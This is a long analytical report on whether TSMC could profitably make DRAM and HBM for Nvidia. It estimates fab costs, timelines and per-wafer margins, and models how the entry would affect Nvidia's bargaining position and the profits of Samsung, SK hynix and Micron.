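Micron's purchase at Tongluo shows what a converted site costs. For $1.8 billion it gets a building with about 300,000 square feet of cleanroom, or $6,000 per square foot, but it has to install DRAM machines itself. Suppose that such a site can process 50,000 wafers a month, and that the machines cost $150 million for each thousand wafers of monthly capacity. That is a rough assumption for flat DRAM:

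machines = 50 × $150 million = $7.5 billion

total = $7.5 billion + $1.8 billion = $9.3 billion

The site accounts for about a fifth of the total. At $100 million or $200 million per thousand wafers, the total would be $6.8 billion or $11.8 billion. The extra etching and deposition machines for layered DRAM would probably raise the total further. A new building might cost twice as much as the Tongluo site, which would add about a fifth to the total. TSMC could afford it either way, since even $11.8 billion is less than a quarter of what it planned to invest in 2026.

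The stronger argument for conversion is that it is faster than building a new fab. Micron expects significant output from Tongluo in the second half of 2027, one and a half to two years after it signed the letter of intent. A new fab usually takes about three years from the start of construction to volume production. TSMC also has experience converting plants. In 2024 it bought a display factory in Tainan from Innolux for about NT$17 billion to use for packaging. The former Acer fab was processing 10,000 wafers a month for foundry customers at the end of 1999, four months after TSMC bought its first stake.

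In both the Acer and the Tongluo projects, however, the buyer already had a process to put into the building, whereas TSMC has no DRAM process. If TSMC needs until 2031 to develop layered cells, it can build a new fab in the meantime without causing a delay, while a converted fab would stand idle or make something else. Buying a plant in the next year or two would make sense mainly for flat DRAM with a licensed process. Such a purchase would therefore suggest that TSMC was planning a product it could make sooner than layered DRAM.

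### When TSMC's memory could arrive

Once TSMC had finished development and construction, Nvidia would have to test the memory before buying it in volume. This qualification can take six months if all goes well, and much longer otherwise. Samsung announced its twelve-layer HBM3E in February 2024 but reportedly did not pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025. Samsung had made HBM for years by then, so TSMC could hardly count on a quicker result.

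The table assumes TSMC began in November 2026. The last column adds six to eighteen months of testing to the flat DRAM dates. For layered DRAM, it adds nothing if testing overlaps with development, and up to a year if it doesn't.

| Route | Model for the schedule | First volume output | Approved by Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat DRAM, using a partner's finished process in a converted fab | Micron at Tongluo, about 20 months | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 to early 2030 |
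| Flat DRAM, using acquired technology that still needs work | CXMT, 3 years | End of 2029 | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 |
| Layered DRAM | Samsung's 4F² programme, about 5½ years | Mid-2032 | Mid-2032 to mid-2033 |

Layered DRAM would arrive at least a year and a half after the end of 2030, when SK hynix expects the shortage to end.

The fastest route would bring useful supply before then, but it requires a memory maker to license a current process while its own output is sold out. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have little reason to do that. Nanya might, because it lacks TSMC's money and access to Nvidia, but its technology is behind that of the other three. The dates also leave no time for negotiating a licence. TSMC is therefore unlikely to relieve the present shortage by making memory cells itself, and the case for making them depends on what DRAM will be worth in the 2030s.

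### What a wafer earns in logic and in memory

TSMC gives up something with every memory wafer if it could have used the same space, engineers and money for logic. A rough comparison needs the gross profit on each kind of wafer:

gross profit = gigabytes per wafer × price per gigabyte − cost of the wafer

This calculation uses the earlier figures of 2,500 gigabytes per flat DRAM wafer and $15 per gigabyte in autumn 2026. Growth in revenue and shipments over the past year implies a price of around $3.50 per gigabyte in autumn 2025, which can represent an ordinary year. At a cost of $6,000 per wafer, an established producer would earn a margin of 31 per cent at the 2025 price and 84 per cent at the 2026 price, close to producers' actual margins.

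Trade press reports in 2025 commonly put TSMC's prices for logic wafers at about $20,000 at 3 nanometres and $30,000 at 2 nanometres. TSMC's gross margin was about 60 per cent that year, and the table applies that margin to both prices. With the yields from the earlier example, 50 per cent for the newcomer and 90 per cent for the established makers, the newcomer in the table gets only about 1,390 gigabytes from each wafer.

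| Wafer | Revenue | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre logic | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| 2-nanometre logic | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| DRAM at autumn 2026 prices, established producer | $37,500 | $31,500 |
| DRAM at autumn 2026 prices, newcomer | $20,800 | $14,800 |
| DRAM at ordinary prices, established producer | $8,750 | $2,750 |
| DRAM at ordinary prices, newcomer | $4,900 | loss of $1,100 |

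In autumn 2026, even a newcomer with poor yields would earn more from a DRAM wafer than TSMC earns from a 3-nanometre one. At ordinary prices, an established producer earns less than a quarter as much. If p is the share of years in which DRAM sells at boom prices, and the rest are ordinary, an established producer's DRAM matches 3-nanometre logic when:

p × 31,500 + (1 − p) × 2,750 = 12,000, so p = 0.32

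DRAM prices would have to be as high as in 2026 about one year in three, or more than half the time to match 2-nanometre logic. Nothing in the industry's history suggests booms that frequent, and the calculation leaves out gluts, when prices fall well below $3.50.

Comparing revenue per wafer somewhat overstates logic's advantage, because an advanced logic wafer goes through more steps and the same cleanroom can process more DRAM wafers. But even with twice as many wafers, DRAM at ordinary prices would bring in $5,500 for every $12,000 from 3-nanometre logic. The comparison matters less if TSMC uses an old plant that is unsuitable for advanced logic. TSMC would then give up other uses of the building, such as packaging, along with the engineers' time and the money for machines.

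Steady earnings also help TSMC commit billions to each new process years before it sells the first chip. Its earnings are steady because customers keep ordering and prices change slowly. A large DRAM business could lose money in the same years that weak demand for electronics left TSMC's logic fabs half empty. The two downturns coincided in 2001, when TSMC used only 51 per cent of its capacity and DRAM prices were collapsing.

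### What could change TSMC's mind

Nvidia could take over much of this risk, for example by paying in advance. TSMC has long accepted deposits from customers to reserve capacity, and held about $23 million in such deposits at the end of 2003. Memory buyers now commit far larger sums. Parekh writes that Apple has taken on $33 billion in new purchase obligations to secure supply, more than three times the $9.3 billion estimated above for a converted fab.

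A deposit alone would not be enough, because it would not protect TSMC if Nvidia took the memory but paid only a depressed market price. Under its earlier agreements, TSMC credited deposits against the price of wafers as it delivered them, so they worked like interest-free loans. A deposit from Nvidia would spare TSMC from financing the fab itself and compensate it if Nvidia backed out of the deal.

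A guaranteed price would. For a DRAM wafer to earn the same $12,000 as a 3-nanometre wafer, the price has to be:

(12,000 + 6,000) ÷ 2,500 = $7.20 per gigabyte

With the newcomer's yield, it has to be about $13. Both figures are below the average market price of autumn 2026, so Nvidia could match TSMC's logic profits without paying more than it would for memory today. The contract would also have to fix a minimum volume, because a guaranteed price covers only the chips Nvidia orders. These figures are for flat DRAM. A layered wafer would cost more but should also hold more memory, and nobody yet knows which effect will be larger.

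The guarantee would be expensive for Nvidia if DRAM prices fell. A fab with 50,000 wafers a month would produce 1.5 billion gigabytes a year. At a guaranteed price of $7.20 a gigabyte and a market price of $3.50, Nvidia would overpay by about $5.6 billion a year, or 2.6 per cent of the $216 billion in revenue it reported for the financial year that ended in January 2026. Nvidia could afford that as insurance, but a contract for layered DRAM would have to cover the mid-2030s, and neither company can forecast prices that far ahead.

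## Whether TSMC memory would make Nvidia less dependent on its suppliers

A TSMC memory fab could give Nvidia another source of memory in the 2030s, but until then Nvidia would still need Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Nvidia would also rely more on TSMC, which already makes its processors and joins them to their memory. To gain some control sooner, Nvidia has designed its own base die for HBM and reportedly wants TSMC to make it for all three producers. A common base die makes it easier to move orders between producers, but only if the others have memory to sell.

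### How Nvidia buys memory

Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 Rubin graphics processors and 36 Vera central processors. Each Rubin has eight stacks of HBM4, so a rack needs 576. On 1 December 2026 an Nvidia vice-president, Ian Buck, said that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. At 288 gigabytes for each Rubin and 1,536 for each Vera, that takes:

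HBM4 = 1,000 × 72 × 288 = 20.7 million gigabytes a month

low-power DRAM = 1,000 × 36 × 1,536 = 55.3 million gigabytes a month

At the earlier round figure of 2,500 gigabytes per ordinary wafer, and with each bit of HBM taking four times as much wafer area, this is about 33,000 wafers a month for HBM and 22,000 for low-power DRAM. A TSMC fab with 50,000 wafers a month and a newcomer's yield could cover about half of the total. Nvidia also sells other systems, and Vera Rubin brought in only $20 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue between August and October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). So even a large TSMC fab would leave Nvidia buying most of its memory elsewhere.

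Nvidia doesn't publish how it divides its HBM orders. It is the largest buyer, so the split probably resembles the whole market's in the second quarter, when SK hynix had half of the revenue and Samsung a third. Sources disagree about whether Micron supplies HBM4 for Vera Rubin. Korea Economic Daily's *Nvidia’s ‘monster AI chip’ heart to rely only on Samsung and SK* reported that Nvidia had left Micron out. But Micron announced at Nvidia's developer conference in March that it was making HBM4 for Vera Rubin in high volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026). Micron's public announcement, which named its customer, is better evidence than the newspaper's unnamed source, though Micron's order could still be small.

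Nvidia has more choice of suppliers for low-power DRAM, which makes up almost three-quarters of the memory in a Vera Rubin rack. It has reportedly added Taiwan's Nanya as a supplier (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA Taps Taiwanese Nanya Technology's LPDDR5X Memory For Vera Rubin Platform*). Nvidia therefore depends most on the three large producers for HBM.

Nvidia has tried to secure its memory supply by signing longer contracts. In June it signed a multi-year agreement with SK hynix to develop memory together and buy it (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement*). A month later Nvidia and SK Group announced a partnership worth more than $500 billion. Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Secures SK Hynix HBM Memory In $500B AI Infrastructure Deal* that it includes long-term supply of HBM4 for Vera Rubin. The figure also covers large data centres, and Chen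 (2026) reported in *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM* that the two sides had signed letters of intent, so the $500 billion should not be counted as a memory order.

Nvidia reported that its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to late July. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the increase was "primarily for memory procurement", in a statement quoted by Jon Peddie Research. *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등* (박, 2026) reports that the commitments had reached $390 billion by late October, and that Nvidia again named multi-year memory contracts as a main cause. The total also includes other parts and production capacity. Nvidia will pay most of this money later, whereas Micron has already collected cash deposits from its customers.

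These contracts secure supply but don't protect Nvidia from high prices. Its gross margin was 74.9 per cent in the third quarter, and it forecast 71–72 per cent for the fourth because component costs have risen and it can't charge more for orders it has already accepted. On forecast quarterly revenue of $130 billion, a fall of 3.4 percentage points, to the middle of that range, would reduce gross profit by about $4.4 billion. Nvidia plans to charge more for new orders and expects a margin of 72–73 per cent in its 2028 financial year, which ends in January 2028. Because it can pass much of the cost of memory on to its customers, finding cheaper memory is less urgent than getting more of it.

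Nvidia still decides whose memory is good enough. Samsung delivered HBM4 samples in July 2025. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans 2027 HBM Logic Die Design* (2025), they reportedly passed the first tests of function and quality within weeks and moved on to pre-production, the last check before volume orders. Samsung said in its results for the first quarter of 2026 that volume sales had begun. Its previous generation had taken far longer, and in November 2024 Asia Business Daily's *Collaboration with Competitor TSMC* reported rumours of disagreements over yield and heat. But strict testing gives Nvidia less power in a shortage, because a producer waiting for approval can switch to making other DRAM, as SK hynix did in 2026.

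### Control through the base die

Through HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, memory makers designed the base die and made it on their own DRAM lines. Transistors made on a DRAM process are slower and less efficient than a foundry's, and HBM4 needed better ones. TSMC announced in May 2024 that it would make base dies for HBM4, and SK hynix became a customer, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC "Direct Production of HBM4 Base Die"* (2024). Samsung used its own foundry. Micron planned to keep its own DRAM process for HBM4 and move to TSMC one generation later because of the cost, as TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025) reported. For SK hynix, TSMC's dies could account for up to a fifth of the cost of making HBM4.

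In August 2025 Taiwan's Commercial Times reported that Nvidia was developing its own base die. The die would likely use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, with small-scale trial production in the second half of 2027, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes Small-Scale HBM Base Die Production in 2027* (2025). A week later the Korean newspaper Hankyung described the aim as reducing the bargaining power of both SK hynix and TSMC. The plan would do more to weaken SK hynix's position than TSMC's, because Nvidia could take its design to any memory maker, but only a few foundries can manufacture a 3-nanometre chip.

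Nvidia announced the technology as NVHBM on 26 August 2026. In standard HBM, the memory controller, which decides when to read, write and refresh data, sits on the processor. An industry standard fixes the connection between the processor and the memory stack, so any maker's stack fits any processor designed to that standard. The connection is wide and fairly slow, with more than 2,000 signal pins in HBM4. NVHBM moves the controller into the stack's base die and replaces the standard connection with a narrower, faster one that Nvidia designed.

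Nvidia promises that, compared with standard HBM4E, NVHBM will provide up to 30 per cent more bandwidth (data transferred per second), use 15 per cent less power and leave up to 25 per cent more room on the processor for computing. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) notes that HBM4E isn't on sale yet and that Nvidia hasn't disclosed its basis for comparison. The firm could check only one claim, a 67 per cent smaller interface, which follows from the number of pins. It adds that the American chip designer Marvell described the same arrangement in December 2024. Nvidia's advantage is in finding customers. It is offering NVHBM to companies that design their own AI chips, starting with Amazon, and says it will use the same technology in its own future processors.

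Nvidia's next step became public on 18 October. It had asked Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process for NVHBM base dies and the same generation of DRAM for the layers above, according to Reuters' *Samsung to use TSMC technology for Nvidia’s next-generation memory chips* (2026), which relayed a Seoul Economic Daily report. The table compares this request with what the producers were doing or planning before. The Samsung and SK hynix entries come from TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026), published in March.

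| Producer | Base die for HBM4 | Earlier plan for HBM4E | Nvidia's reported request for NVHBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Own foundry, 4 nm | Own foundry, 4 nm | TSMC, 3 nm |
| SK hynix | TSMC, 12 nm | TSMC, probably 3 nm | TSMC, 3 nm |
| Micron | Own DRAM process | TSMC | TSMC, 3 nm |

Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung to use TSMC's 3-nanometer process for its next-generation HBM base die because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron's different processes made it hard to get the same performance from one design, according to 張 (2026), in *破天荒！韓媒：三星應輝達要求 下一代HBM基礎晶粒採用台積電3奈米製程*. Using one process would also save Nvidia some of the work of testing each supplier's product separately.

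Samsung had the most to lose, because it could otherwise supply the memory, the base die and the packaging itself. According to *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나* (권, 2026), it was still only considering TSMC in September and had no contract. By October it had reportedly agreed to use TSMC, though it will keep making base dies for standard HBM and for other customers. If the report is right, Nvidia could get its way on design during a shortage, even while losing on price. Samsung wanted to win back HBM orders from SK hynix, and refusing would have put a whole product generation at risk.

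A common base die helps Nvidia by making it easier to switch between the three suppliers. If SK hynix asked too much, Nvidia could move orders to Samsung and would mainly have to test the DRAM layers. A finished NVHBM stack also has few other buyers, which helps Nvidia push for a lower price. Memory makers will therefore want a fixed price before they start.

The same design ties Nvidia more closely to TSMC. If TSMC couldn't deliver base dies, all three memory makers would have to stop making NVHBM, and processors built for NVHBM couldn't use standard HBM instead. Samsung is considering whether its own foundry could make the dies if demand exceeds TSMC's capacity. Having that backup would be valuable to Nvidia even if Samsung never made many of them.

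### What the threat of a new supplier is worth

Nvidia could benefit from TSMC's plan without buying any memory from it if the prospect made the incumbents lower their prices. A simple model of bargaining gives an idea of how much. Let V be what a stack of HBM is worth to Nvidia, r what the seller could get for it elsewhere, and O what Nvidia would gain from its best alternative. At a price p, the seller gains p − r from the deal and Nvidia gains V − p − O. If they split the gains equally:

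p − r = V − p − O

p = (V − O + r) ÷ 2

Suppose V is 100 and r is 60. Without an alternative, Nvidia pays (100 − 0 + 60) ÷ 2 = 80 per stack. If TSMC offered an alternative worth 20, the price would fall to (100 − 20 + 60) ÷ 2 = 70. Nvidia would save 10 per stack even if it still bought every stack from the incumbents.

The shortage works against this by raising r. At a ratio of four to one, a 36-gigabyte stack of HBM4 takes the wafer area of 144 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. At the earlier estimates of $3.50 per gigabyte in autumn 2025 and $15 in autumn 2026, the memory maker gives up:

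autumn 2025: 144 × $3.50 = $504

autumn 2026: 144 × $15 = $2,160

By the formula, half of this increase of about $1,660 goes into the price, adding about $830 per stack and about $6,600 per Rubin processor with eight stacks. To cancel that price rise, TSMC's offer would have to improve Nvidia's alternative by the full $1,660 per stack. Korea Economic Daily described the same effect without quantifying it, reporting that expensive ordinary DRAM gave Samsung more options in its negotiations with Nvidia.

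A high r also limits how far any competitor can lower the price, because no seller will accept less than it could get elsewhere. With r at 60, even an excellent alternative could lower the price only from 80 to 60. If r were 20, as it might be in a glut, the price would start at 60 and could fall to 20.

V is also high. In August, Kress forecast that revenue would grow by about 70 per cent in the 2028 financial year, while customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia’s quarter* (2026). Limited supply explains the difference, so another stack of HBM can mean another processor sold, provided TSMC can supply the processor. If 3-nanometre chips ran short first, extra memory would be worth much less to Nvidia, and the incumbents would lose some of their pricing power.

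TSMC's memory is also uncertain and far away. Suppose that it has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding and would then be worth 20 to Nvidia. The expected value of O is 6, and the price falls from 80 to 77. It falls only for memory delivered once TSMC could supply an approved product, around 2033 for layered DRAM. With equal deliveries each year, and everything else unchanged, the average price under a five-year contract would be:

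| Years covered | Years with possible TSMC supply | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | None | 80 |
| 2030–2034 | 2 | 78.8 |
| 2033–2037 | 5 | 77 |

The 30 per cent is a guess, but doubling it would save only another 3 per stack in the years that matter. The contracts Nvidia is signing now would hardly change. Samsung and SK hynix prefer terms of three to five years, according to Hardware Compass' *Többéves memóriaszerződéseket kötött az NVIDIA* (2026), a Hungarian site's summary of a note by Edgewater Research. Contracts of that length signed at the end of 2026 would expire before TSMC could deliver layered DRAM. Some of SK hynix's customers have asked for more than five years. If Nvidia did the same, it would gain security but commit itself to the incumbents for part of the time when TSMC might compete with them.

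Hardware Compass also reported in August that prices for 2027 would not be final until the end of the year. Nvidia was therefore probably still negotiating when The Information's report appeared, and had a reason to want its suppliers to hear of the plan, though that doesn't establish that Nvidia was the source. The incumbents know how long a new DRAM process takes, so the news is unlikely to have moved prices for 2027. It might have been more useful to Nvidia in persuading them to reserve fab space or cooperate on new designs, since those decisions affect the 2030s.

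### Whether Nvidia would depend too much on TSMC

The main objection to buying memory from TSMC is that Nvidia would then rely on one company for processors, packaging, base dies and memory, with most of the production in Taiwan. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, and strong earthquakes have stopped production there before.

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because an AI processor is useless without either its logic or its memory. Let a be the chance in a given year that Taiwan's fabs stop for a long time, and b the chance that Nvidia loses its memory supply from elsewhere. If the two are independent:

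chance of a stoppage with separate suppliers = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

With a at 2 per cent and b at 0.1 per cent, this comes to about 2.1 per cent. If TSMC made all the memory in Taiwan, the chance would be 2 per cent. The percentages are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. As long as Nvidia's processors come from Taiwan, memory from Korea can't keep its production going if production in Taiwan stops. Nvidia would also keep buying from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan.

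Memory made only in Taiwan would become an added risk for Nvidia once it can get enough processors from elsewhere. TSMC began making Nvidia processors in Arizona in 2025, although it initially had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. If Nvidia eventually had the rest of its production chain in the United States, a disruption in Taiwan could still stop production by cutting off the memory. TSMC could avoid this by making the memory elsewhere, but nobody has reported where a memory fab would be.

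TSMC can already halt Nvidia's business by withholding processors, so being able to withhold some memory as well would add little to its power over Nvidia. The risk of higher prices would grow if the incumbents responded by reserving more of their output for Nvidia's competitors, such as AMD and Google. Nvidia might then need TSMC for half its memory and would have few alternatives if TSMC raised the price. TSMC's chairman has promised steady prices, but Nvidia would want that promise in a contract.

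Nvidia has also been doing the opposite, giving logic orders to a memory maker. Asia Business Daily's *Applying 4nm Process to HBM4, Wafer Evaluation Underway* reported in March that Samsung makes the Groq 3 (spelled "Grok" in the article), an AI chip in Nvidia's range, at its Pyeongtaek site. In June the two companies discussed producing a successor, the LP40, according to Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026). Samsung badly wants foundry customers, so Nvidia can offer it logic orders in return for memory. This trade would reduce Nvidia's reliance on TSMC and improve its access to HBM without requiring a new DRAM process. But Samsung's foundry would have to perform well enough for Nvidia to trust it with more than a secondary chip.

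### Other ways for Nvidia to get more memory

Nvidia would get more memory, and get it sooner, by paying for an incumbent's fab. By the earlier estimates, $9.3 billion would buy a converted fab with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month. An established producer would get almost twice as much memory from it as a newcomer because its yield is higher. Production could start within two or three years because the process already exists. Nvidia's supply commitments grew by $111 billion in the third quarter alone, more than ten times the cost of the fab.

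Such a fab would leave the same companies supplying the market, but it could still lower the price. Suppose Samsung had spare stacks and offered them to Nvidia at 65. Nvidia's alternative in its talks with SK hynix would be worth 100 − 65 = 35, and the price would fall from 80 to (100 − 35 + 60) ÷ 2 = 62.5. Spare capacity at an existing supplier would therefore lower Nvidia's price more than a distant and uncertain offer from TSMC would. Producers dislike spare capacity because it lowers prices, so Nvidia would probably have to pay for it. SK hynix plans to double its memory capacity within five years, but only in step with demand, according to *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026).

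Nvidia can also use less memory in each processor. It originally promised up to a terabyte (about 1,000 gigabytes) of HBM4E for its next model, Rubin Ultra, which is due in the second half of 2027. By August it was testing at least three versions, some with only 192 or 256 gigabytes, because it feared that HBM4E would be scarce. Eight stacks with eight layers each, instead of the twelve layers in Rubin's stacks, would hold 192 gigabytes, and the same number of DRAM chips would supply more processors.

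Samsung and SK hynix aim to start volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*. The shorter stacks may be easier to cool and package, but customers might need more processors to run a large model. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, saw Nvidia's tests as a sign that memory suppliers were gaining power over what gets built in 2027.

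For the 2030s, Nvidia could consider designs that split the work between a memory maker and a foundry. SK hynix proposed one for 3D DRAM at a company forum on 8 September, in which SK hynix would make the cells and have the control circuits made in a logic process. Its American subsidiary has been hiring engineers to design the logic part with an unnamed American customer, 권 reported in September. Nobody has said that the customer is Nvidia or that the foundry is TSMC. But such a project would give Nvidia much of what it reportedly wants from TSMC, including influence over the design, and would leave the capacitor, which is difficult to make, to a company that knows how to make it. SK hynix would still supply the cells.

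Intel and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, are developing a substitute for HBM called Z-Angle Memory, or ZAM. SoftBank set up a company, SAIMEMORY, in December 2024 to develop stacked DRAM with Intel's technology. ZAM connects its stacked DRAM chips differently from HBM and is intended to hold more data and use less power. The companies hope to have prototypes in about 2027 and a product around the end of the decade, a few years before TSMC's layered DRAM could be ready.

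ZAM could weaken the hold that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have on stacking, but SAIMEMORY has no DRAM fab and needs another company to make the cells. If one of those three made them, Nvidia would still depend on it. Using a smaller producer, such as Taiwan's PSMC, would make Nvidia more independent, but PSMC's older processes put less memory on each wafer. Nvidia would also have to design a processor for ZAM years before it knew whether anyone could supply enough of it.

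## What a fourth large producer would do to Samsung, SK hynix and Micron

In a standard economic model, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would each lose about a third of their profit if TSMC became as large in DRAM as any one of them. TSMC is unlikely to become that large. One or two fabs would give it a few per cent of the market, and the incumbents' own new fabs would lower prices more. A small TSMC memory business would be most awkward for SK hynix, which buys its base dies from TSMC and appears to sell more to Nvidia than Samsung does.

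### Four producers of equal size

In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described how a few sellers of the same product compete when each decides how much to make and the market sets the price. Suppose that n equal producers make DRAM at a cost of c per gigabyte, and that the price P falls as their total output Q rises:

P = a − b × Q

Here a is the price at which nobody would buy any memory, and b is the fall in price for each extra gigabyte. A producer that makes q gigabytes while the others together make R earns:

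profit = (a − b × (q + R) − c) × q

It does best at the output where one more gigabyte would add nothing to its profit:

a − c − b × R − 2 × b × q = 0

Since the producers are equal, R = (n − 1) × q. This gives:

output of each: q = (a − c) ÷ (b × (n + 1))

margin over cost: P − c = (a − c) ÷ (n + 1)

profit of each = (a − c)² ÷ (b × (n + 1)²)

The table sets a − c and b to 1, which doesn't affect the percentages.

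| | Three producers | Four producers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin over cost | 1/4 | 1/5 | −20% |
| Output of each | 1/4 | 1/5 | −20% |
| Total output | 3/4 | 4/5 | +6.7% |
| Profit of each | 1/16 | 1/25 | −36% |

Each incumbent's profit falls further than its margin because it earns less per gigabyte and sells fewer gigabytes. Total output rises only a little because the incumbents cut their output by three-quarters of what the newcomer adds.

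DRAM makers rarely cut back like this, since they have already paid for their fabs. If each incumbent kept making 1/4, the newcomer would do best by making 1/8. The margin would then fall to 1/8, and each incumbent would lose 50 per cent of its profit instead of 36 per cent. The newcomer would earn only 1/64, which is 61 per cent less than if the incumbents had cut output. A potential entrant therefore has to consider how willing the incumbents are to make less.

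The loss would also be larger if the incumbents had been holding back output together. Three companies acting as a monopoly would each earn 1/12, and a fall to 1/25 would cut each company's profit by 52 per cent. American buyers of conventional DRAM filed an antitrust suit on 25 June 2026, according to SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its US share sale. The suit alone doesn't establish that the producers coordinated.

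To match the incumbents, TSMC would have to make a quarter of the world's DRAM. At $15 per gigabyte, quarterly revenue of $192.6 billion implies world output of about 4.3 billion gigabytes a month. The market would be slightly larger with four producers, and supplying a quarter of it would take about 457,000 wafers a month at 2,500 gigabytes per wafer. By the earlier estimate of $9.3 billion for every 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity, the fabs would cost about $85 billion, well over a year of TSMC's total investment. CXMT took about seven years to reach a tenth of the market, and it might become the fourth large producer before TSMC does. TSMC would then be the fifth, and its entry would cut each producer's profit by another 31 per cent.

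### A small entrant in a market short of capacity

A small entrant calls for a different calculation. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix 1H26 Chip Facility Investment Up 35%* (2026) reports that both companies ran their memory lines at full capacity in the first half of the year. While that lasts, the incumbents can't quickly make more memory and have no reason to make less, so the effect on price depends on the buyers. Economists measure buyers' response with the elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent:

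price change ≈ −added supply ÷ ε

If TSMC makes a share s of all DRAM bits, it increases the supply from other producers by a fraction s ÷ (1 − s). The wafer and cost figures below assume an established producer's memory per wafer and yield in 2026.

| TSMC's share of bits | Added supply | Wafers a month | Cost of fabs | Price change, ε = 0.5 | Price change, ε = 1 | Price change, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
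| 1% | 1.0% | 17,000 | $3 billion | −2.0% | −1.0% | −0.5% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 90,000 | $17 billion | −10.5% | −5.3% | −2.6% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 190,000 | $35 billion | −22.2% | −11.1% | −5.6% |

The elasticities are assumptions. A low value suits data centres in the short run, because an AI processor is useless without memory and costs much more than the memory. A higher value suits makers of phones and laptops, especially over several years, because they can fit less memory when it is expensive. The formula also overstates large price changes. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, a 10 per cent share lowers the price by 19 per cent, rather than the 22 per cent the formula gives.

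Even these shares may be hard to reach. A fab processing 50,000 wafers a month would supply about 3 per cent of 2026 output with an established producer's yield, and less than 2 per cent with a newcomer's. The market will probably be much larger by 2032. If it grew by 20 per cent a year, TSMC would need three times as many bits for the same share.

The incumbents' profits would fall by more than the price:

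percentage change in profit = percentage change in price ÷ profit margin

If TSMC took 5 per cent of the market and the price elasticity of demand were 1, the DRAM price would fall by 5.3 per cent. That would reduce profit by 6.6 per cent at SK hynix's recent margin of 80 per cent, and by 17.5 per cent at a more ordinary margin of 30 per cent. TSMC's layered DRAM would probably arrive after the boom, when margins would be lower and the same price cut would take a much larger share of the incumbents' profits.

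The formula gives the change in prices relative to what they would otherwise have been, so prices can still rise if demand grows fast enough. SK hynix expects to ship around 25 per cent more DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). If its share of bits is close to its 29 per cent share of revenue, that increase alone would add about 7 per cent to world shipments, more than TSMC would add with a 5 per cent share. TrendForce nevertheless expects contract prices to rise by 10–15 per cent that quarter.

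New fabs will add much more capacity. Yu, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s Record US IPO Tests the AI Trade’s Hottest Corner*, expects SK hynix's first fab at Yongin to raise the company's capacity by roughly 60 per cent by 2030. If its DRAM capacity grew at the same rate, the increase would equal about 17 per cent of the world's 2026 DRAM output. In Yu's main forecast, this fab and expansion by Samsung, Micron and Chinese producers will improve the balance of supply and demand. This is more optimistic for buyers than SK hynix's forecast of a shortage until 2030.

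The evidence from 2026 favours the small-entrant model over Cournot's. In Cournot's model, each producer's margin as a share of the price equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand. CXMT's share is less than half of Micron's, so its margin should also be less than half of Micron's, or about 37 per cent if Micron's is 87 per cent. CXMT's actual gross margin was 89.5 per cent. Its stronger position in China may explain part of the difference, but a shortage that lifts everyone's prices explains it better.

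Cournot's model is more useful for the 2030s, when producers will have had time to choose how much capacity to build. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that companies that first build capacity and then compete on price can reach Cournot's result. The 36 per cent from Cournot's model could therefore apply if TSMC built many fabs over a decade, while the small-entrant table fits one or two fabs better.

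### How much each company depends on HBM and Nvidia

HBM accounts for a smaller share of the incumbents' DRAM revenue than its importance to AI suggests. The table divides Bernstein's estimates of third-quarter HBM sales by TrendForce's figures for total DRAM revenue. Micron's HBM sales are a rougher estimate, based on its 18 per cent share in the second quarter.

| Producer | HBM sales, Q3 2026 | HBM as share of DRAM revenue | Sales to Nvidia, first half of 2026 |
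|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | $7.6 billion | 14% | 13.35% of company revenue |
| Samsung | $8.7 billion | 12% | Not among the five largest customers |
| Micron | About $3.5 billion | 9% | No figure |

These shares are low because ordinary DRAM has become expensive. If its price fell from $15 to $3.50 per gigabyte while HBM sales held steady, HBM would make up about 41 per cent of SK hynix's DRAM revenue. Once the shortage ends, the incumbents will depend more on HBM, and therefore on Nvidia.

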